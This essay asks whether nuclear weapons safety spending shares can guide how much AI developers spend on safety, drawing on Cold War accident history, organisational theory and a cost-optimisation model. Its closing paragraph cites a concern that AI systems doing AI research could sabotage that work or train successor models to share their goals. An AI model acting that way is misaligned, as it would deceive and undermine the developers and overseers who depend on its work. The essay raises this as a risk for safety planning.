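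Other comparisons use a different nuclear figure or a different budget. ptd's proposal to reserve 25% of compute for safety relied on the construction costs of nuclear power plants. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, compares spending on AI alignment with the whole US military budget, which it says is 8,000 times larger. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also looks to the Cold War for a standard, but it considers the level of risk that society accepted from nuclear systems rather than the money spent on reducing that risk.

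The argument from the weapons budget therefore has to be reconstructed. It needs five premises:

1. Analysts can measure the safety share of nuclear weapons spending.
2. The share reflects a considered judgment of what safety is worth.
3. The money bought adequate safety.
4. The need for safety spending grows in proportion to total spending.
5. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that matter for safety spending.

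If all five claims were true, an AI developer would have a good reason to spend about the same share on safety as a nuclear weapons program does, but that reason is much weaker if any of them is false.

### Can analysts measure the share?

One objection to using the nuclear share as a benchmark for AI is that it ranges from 0.23% to 31.6% of the warhead account, depending on what counts as safety. Total nuclear spending is also uncertain because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) noted, the United States had never tracked it comprehensively.

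A defender of the benchmark can reply that the uncertainty shrinks once people agree on a definition of safety. If safety means surety, a reasonable range for the warhead account is 9% to 18%, and many useful economic estimates are no more precise.

The harder problem is finding an AI figure that covers the same things. Guards and secure transport make up 62% of the 11.1% share, while Anthropic's 6% covers only research. A closer match is NNSA's research on surety, which is about 1.4% of what the agency wants to spend on stockpile research and engineering in 2027. Anthropic's share is more than four times as large as that, but the company appears to spend too little when compared with the 11.1% figure. One comparison uses compute and the other uses money, so neither is exact, but they show that an analyst's choice of definition can make an AI developer's safety spending look high or low.

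So the first premise is partly true. Analysts can measure a safety share, but only after choosing which one to measure, and the nuclear budget gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Did officials choose the share?

Some nuclear safety decisions were deliberate trade-offs. Kennedy chose among five priced options for coded locks. Officials who rejected insensitive explosive for the W88 in 1983 knew how much range or how many warheads they would have to give up to use it. Sidney Drell, whose panel criticized that warhead in 1990, came to think redesigning the nuclear parts of weapons for greater safety was no longer justified. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, he weighed the benefit against the harm to reliability, arms control and nonproliferation.

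Many other decisions followed accidents. In September 1980 a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from his wrench, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, causing a fuel leak. Senior officers overruled the local commander's plan to open the silo and let the vapor out. When two mechanics went in to stop the leak, a spark from a fan switch set off an explosion that killed one of them and threw the nine-megaton warhead 200 yards. The warhead's conventional explosive did not go off, and the secretary of the Air Force told reporters afterward that the missile was perfectly safe.

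The political scientist Scott Sagan tells this story in *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. He credits Damascus and other accidents with important improvements, including less sensitive explosives and better switches. Sandia's engineers had already developed most of these by 1980, so the accidents probably did more to make officials willing to pay for existing ideas than to produce new ones.

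Rivalry between institutions also affected what the country spent. Sandia's engineers, notably Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, often had to overcome senior Air Force officers and civilians who feared a loss of readiness. Peurifoy began pressing for changes to older weapons in 1973. He made little headway until 1989, when Senator John Glenn happened to visit the laboratory, heard his case and took it to the energy secretary. The country's spending therefore depended partly on chance and did not reflect a very considered judgment.

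The Drell panel found the same weakness in the system as a whole. Cold War programs prioritized explosive yield for a given weight and missile range, and officials treated safety as less urgent. The panel wanted the Energy Department's representative to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council whenever it dealt with safety, because the other two members came from the Defense Department. It also proposed a permanent team of critics for every weapon system, with direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy. These recommendations suggest that the existing process had not been weighing safety properly.

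The nuclear share came out of decades of bargaining between laboratories and armed services, which may not have produced a sensible budget. Bargaining works well only if each side is well informed and has some power. For long periods the safety engineers had little power, and the officials who controlled the money did not know how unsafe the older weapons were.

The share also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. It falls in the 2027 request mainly because NNSA wants to build factories.

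Walske's 1968 limits were a considered judgment about acceptable risk, not about spending. Meeting them with a cheaper safety switch would have lowered the safety share, even if everyone valued safety just as much.

### Did the money buy adequate safety?

No nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and nobody has launched one without authority or because of a false alarm. This is the best evidence that the United States spent enough on safety. Sagan examined it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records to test two theories about organizations that run dangerous technology.

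High-reliability theory is the optimistic one, because it holds that a well-designed organization can compensate for people's mistakes. *High reliability organizations* (2019) reproduces Sagan's list of what such organizations have in common: leaders who put safety first, backup systems, independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a problem to act on it, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

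The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

Sagan concluded that the pessimistic theory fit the nuclear record better, as Rowan (2015) explains in *A Perfect Record*. Some of his evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California during the crisis because the test was already scheduled. Radars falsely indicated missiles coming from Cuba. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace from Alaska, and Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles. None of these events involved a failed lock or a burning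 warhead, and better warhead design would not have prevented them.

Sagan also argues that extra safeguards can backfire because they make a system more complicated and its operators more confident. At Minot in 2007, nobody checked the six missiles properly because everyone assumed someone else would. In a case like that, paying for another layer of checking might raise the safety share but make the weapons less safe.

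Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject both theories. They point out that the classic examples of high reliability are easier cases than they look. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart so there is time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Backups are among the most expensive and least effective ways to make a system safe. In 1966 a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Removing a hazard or simplifying the design usually works better and costs less. If they are right, a high safety share could be a sign that engineers designed the system badly.

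The clean record itself is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the chance of an accidental or mistaken nuclear explosion were 1% a year. The chance of getting through 80 years without one would be

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of 80 clean years would be 92%, only about twice the chance with a risk ten times higher. At 95% confidence, 80 clean years rule out only a constant risk above about 3.7% a year.

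The record is also harder to interpret for full nuclear war. If a false alarm had started one, there might be nobody left to study the record, so survivors will tend to find no such war in it, however dangerous the past was. This matters much less for an accidental explosion of a single bomb, which would leave plenty of witnesses, so the record is better evidence about warhead design than about command and control.

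Risk assessments can't fully make up for the shortage of data. Rowan describes three problems with them: there are few events to learn from, analysts may overlook a way the system could fail, and the organizations that build and operate the weapons also assess them. Estimates of human error can be especially flimsy. One published estimate, with no supporting evidence, is that a trained Navy operator has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing a power button too early.

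Still, the 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are some evidence that safety efforts worked. The Drell panel also found that no accident had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968, but that improvement came largely from ending the alert, which probably saved money. Individual officers also prevented disasters by distrusting what their screens showed, sometimes against protocol, and their skepticism was not paid for by any safety program.

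In a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had been less successful than people knew but more successful than they should have expected. That judgment falls well short of showing that the spending was adequate, and it gives no reason to think a different share would have failed.

### Does the need for safety grow with the budget?

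A fixed percentage makes sense only if a program with twice the budget needs twice as much safety spending. A simple model shows when this is true.

Suppose that without any safety spending, a catastrophe has probability p each year and would cost L. Spending S on safety reduces the probability to p·e^(−kS), where k measures how effective the spending is. The total yearly cost is the safety spending plus the expected loss that remains:

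S + p·e^(−kS)·L

This total is lowest when the last dollar of safety spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when kpL·e^(−kS) = 1. Solving for S gives

S* = ln(kpL) / k

If kpL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, so the best amount to spend is zero. The total budget does not appear in the formula.

As an example with invented numbers, let p be 1% a year, L be $10 trillion and k be 1 per $1 billion, so that each billion dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The expected loss without safety spending is $100 billion a year. The best amount to spend is ln(100) billion dollars, or about $4.6 billion, which cuts the risk to 0.01% a year. That is 17% of a $27 billion budget, roughly the size of NNSA's warhead request, but only 4.6% of a $100 billion budget. Programs with the same danger and the same remedies should spend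 the same amount on safety whatever their total budgets, so the safety share should be lower in a larger program.

The best amount to spend is not very sensitive to the size of the loss. If a catastrophe cost ten times as much, the best amount would rise by only $2.3 billion, to $6.9 billion. The effectiveness of the spending matters more. The best amount would rise to $23 billion if a given reduction in risk cost ten times as much, but fall to zero if it cost a hundred times as much, because safety spending would no longer be worth it.

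In this model the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found the same ceiling for spending on information security in 2002, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents. The ceiling is a percentage of the expected loss rather than of the budget, and in the example it is $37 billion, more than the whole warhead request.

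Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same kind of curve to study the risk that AI will cause human extinction. His main case assumes that the risk is 1% over a decade, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values an American life at about $10 million, the figure that US agencies use, and puts no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

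Jones's answer also depends heavily on how well the spending works. It falls to 7.2% of GDP if a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, but it also falls, to 12.5%, if a year's GDP would remove 80%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them the best amount was zero. Even 1% of American GDP is roughly $290 billion, more than ten times the warhead request. As with Gan's model, nobody has measured the effect of the spending, so these results are more useful for identifying the relevant factors than for setting a budget. Those factors are the risk, the value of what people could lose and the effectiveness of the spending, not the size of the AI industry's budget.

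Both models assume the dangerous project will go ahead and address how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether society should accept the project at all. They calculate that a planner acting for everyone would accept a one-time risk of extinction from advanced AI only if it were below 0.28%. A project whose risk exceeds such a limit is unacceptable, whatever share of its budget goes to safety, unless that spending brings the risk below the limit.

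A defender of the fixed percentage will object that a bigger AI budget buys more powerful models, which are more dangerous. So suppose the budget grows from $27 billion to $100 billion and some of the other numbers change with it.

| What changes as the budget grows | Best amount at $100 billion | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.6 billion | 4.6% |
| Risk rises in proportion, to 3.7% a year | $5.9 billion | 5.9% |
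| Each safety dollar becomes proportionally less effective | $12.2 billion | 12.2% |
| Both | $17.1 billion | 17.1% |

Growing risk alone does little to justify a fixed share. When the budget and the risk both rise 3.7-fold, the best amount to spend on safety rises by only 28%. An increase in probability alone could not justify spending 17% of the larger budget on safety, because the probability would have to exceed 2,500. The share stays constant only if the risk grows and safety dollars lose effectiveness at the same rate.

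Whether safety measures lose effectiveness as a program grows depends on the kind of work. A second plutonium plant needs a second force of guards, and a company with twice as many AI agents has twice as many actions to monitor. A fixed share is a sensible rule of thumb for such work. It makes less sense for research, because engineers can use one good strong-link design in a hundred warheads or ten thousand, and a reliable method for detecting deception in AI models would also be easy to copy.

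Gan nevertheless assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. Under that assumption, a larger company has to use more compute on safety to learn at the same speed. This could be right if each new generation of models brings problems that older methods can't solve, but it would be wrong if safety researchers are mostly accumulating knowledge that stays useful.

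### Is AI enough like a nuclear weapon?

Nuclear weapons and AI could both cause a rare disaster far larger than any ordinary accident, and fear of a rival pushes people to move quickly on both. AI developers also face a version of the always/never rule, since they want a model to carry out legitimate requests reliably and refuse dangerous ones.

But American warheads are a mature technology. Their basic designs date from the Cold War, and engineers have spent decades burning, dropping and dismantling them. AI developers replace their models much more often, and installed compute doubles every six months in Gan's main scenario, so a test of last year's model may not apply to this year's.

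Engineers also know most of the ways a warhead can fail, such as fire, impact, stray electricity and corrosion. Dulac and colleagues stress that the organizations with the best safety records had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work. They contrast these organizations with the Space Shuttle program. The Shuttle had somewhat more than 4,000 critical components and flew with over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. Its engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank and still did not fully understand why. AI developers cannot fully explain how their own models work, so they are more like the Shuttle program than the organizations with the best records.

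Software failures also tend to start earlier than hardware accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines military accidents involving software and traces them largely to decisions by procurement officials and contractors that made the eventual users likely to fail. If AI is similar, much of the important safety work happens while developers are building a model. The nuclear equivalent is spending on safety features within warhead programs, which the 11.1% figure leaves out.

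Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in ownership. The US government pays for its weapons, sets the safety rules and can order the Air Force to unload its bombers without risking bankruptcy. An AI company that slows down on its own may lose customers to a competitor. Government ownership does not reliably lead to care, however, since the US government took more than a decade to fix weapons it knew were unsafe.

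The most important economic difference is who would bear the loss. In the earlier example, a catastrophe costs $10 trillion. If the developer's owners can lose at most the value of their company, $100 billion, their expected loss is $1 billion a year. kpL is then 1, and the safety spending that best serves their interests is zero, while the best amount for society is still $4.6 billion. Companies have other motives, including their employees' consciences and the fear of regulation, but an owner's financial interest can justify far less spending than the public needs. Jones makes a similar point and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A government would not bear the whole loss from a nuclear mistake either, since many of the victims might be foreigners, but it would bear much more of it than a company's shareholders would.

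These differences could make the nuclear share a minimum for AI. As a matter of public policy, it is plausible that AI needs more safety spending than a warhead if it changes faster, is less well understood and is in private hands. But this does not follow automatically, because a dollar of safety spending may achieve less when a danger is poorly understood. In the model, that can either raise the best amount of spending or reduce it to zero. If researchers don't yet know how to make an AI system safe, it may be better to delay building it.

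### The shares applied to a $10 billion developer

The nuclear shares would give an AI developer with a $10 billion budget four very different figures for safety spending. The last column gives a rough AI equivalent of what each share pays for, and each row includes the rows above it.

| Reading | Share | Safety budget | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.23% | $23 million | Research on safeguards for future models |
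| Middle | 3.4% | $340 million | Upkeep of safeguards for current models; protection against sabotage |
| Broad | 11.1% | $1.1 billion | Security for model weights, data centers and offices |
| Widest | 31.6% | $3.2 billion | Routine testing and most research on how models work |

If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, the smallest budget pays for 23 people and the largest for 3,200. Both figures are derived from the same nuclear budget, so a company could cite the smaller figure to argue that it already does plenty, and a critic could cite the larger to argue that the company is negligent.

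The developer would do better to estimate its risk directly, although that is also very uncertain. With the invented numbers from the model, it should spend $4.6 billion, or 46% of its budget, which is more than any of the nuclear shares. If the probability of catastrophe without safety spending were 0.01% a year instead of 1%, the developer should spend nothing. It cannot use the nuclear shares to choose between these answers, because they contain no information about how dangerous its AI models are.

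### A minimum, a consistency check or a checklist

The nuclear figures are poorly suited to setting even a minimum share for AI safety spending. A minimum would not have to be the ideal amount, only low enough that careful developers already meet it and high enough to affect careless ones. A minimum of 0.23% would affect hardly anyone, and a minimum of 11.1% would be based mostly on the cost of guards and armored trucks.

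Lifland and colleagues suggest a minimum for AI safety research that does not rely on nuclear budgets. Companies would start by devoting about 5% of their compute to safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if they secretly used all of it to improve capabilities. They would have to publish the results, so their competitors would benefit from any disguised capabilities work. If the research seemed to be improving safety, the government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. In Gan's model, however, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so it is most valuable when companies acquire it early, and a minimum that starts low and rises would miss some of that benefit.

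Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer a limit on risk. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but they want the greatest slowdown when models are most dangerous. They give the example of an average existential risk of roughly 1% per month for each company, which they admit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Even so, setting a tolerable risk and then paying to meet it is much closer to what nuclear officials did in 1968 than setting a spending share would be. However, Walske's engineers could test switches and explosives separately, while nobody has a comparable way to calculate the risk from an AI company. The think tank IFP proposes a compromise in which companies would shift resources toward safety or wider use of AI only after automated AI research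 crossed a specified danger threshold.

The nuclear share could also serve as a consistency check. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* argues that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. This does not follow, because the best amount to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In the model, if safety spending is equally effective against two dangers with expected losses of $80 trillion and $10 billion a year, the best amounts to spend are $11.3 billion and $2.3 billion. These budgets differ by a factor of about five, although the expected losses differ by a factor of 8,000.

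A better version of the check is to ask companies to explain their spending. If a company's leaders publicly compare AI to nuclear weapons, a legislator can ask why the company spends less on guarding its most dangerous models than NNSA spends on guarding plutonium. The leaders may have a good answer, such as that encryption is cheaper than armed officers, or they may have none, which would also be useful to know.

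The benchmark is most promising as a checklist of what to fund. Nuclear safety work includes several functions that most dangerous technologies need, and an AI developer can check whether it has an equivalent of each.

| Nuclear function | Possible AI equivalent | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Approval by several people before anyone can copy a model's weights | Outside testers try to get around it and fail |
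| Accident-resistant design | Limited permissions; an automatic stop when monitoring fails | The stop works in unusual conditions, not only in routine tests |
| Independent review | Reviewers outside the product team who can delay a release | They have delayed or changed some releases |
| Inspection | Unannounced checks of access records and monitoring systems | Inspectors find faults and the company fixes them |

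The last column is necessary because a safeguard can exist without protecting anyone. In 1973, Minuteman missiles would have passed a checklist that covered only whether they had a coded lock, even though the lock was normally set to eight zeros.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that organizations can adopt such practices successfully. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* cites a report on hospitals that used ideas from high-reliability theory and saw serious safety events fall to zero over nine years. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show which changes helped, and staff may also become less willing to report mistakes. Hospitals also have the advantage of seeing many small failures they can learn from.

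A checklist does not set how much to spend on each item, and some of the best items are cheap. The Drell panel's permanent teams of critics would have cost very little compared with a new missile. An AI company could set up similar teams and let them take unresolved disagreements directly to its board.

The nuclear list is also incomplete for AI. Lifland and colleagues worry that AI systems doing AI research could sabotage the work or train the next model to share their goals. A developer that uses AI in this way needs safeguards that no nuclear weapons program has had to pay for, because a warhead cannot interfere with the design of its successor.
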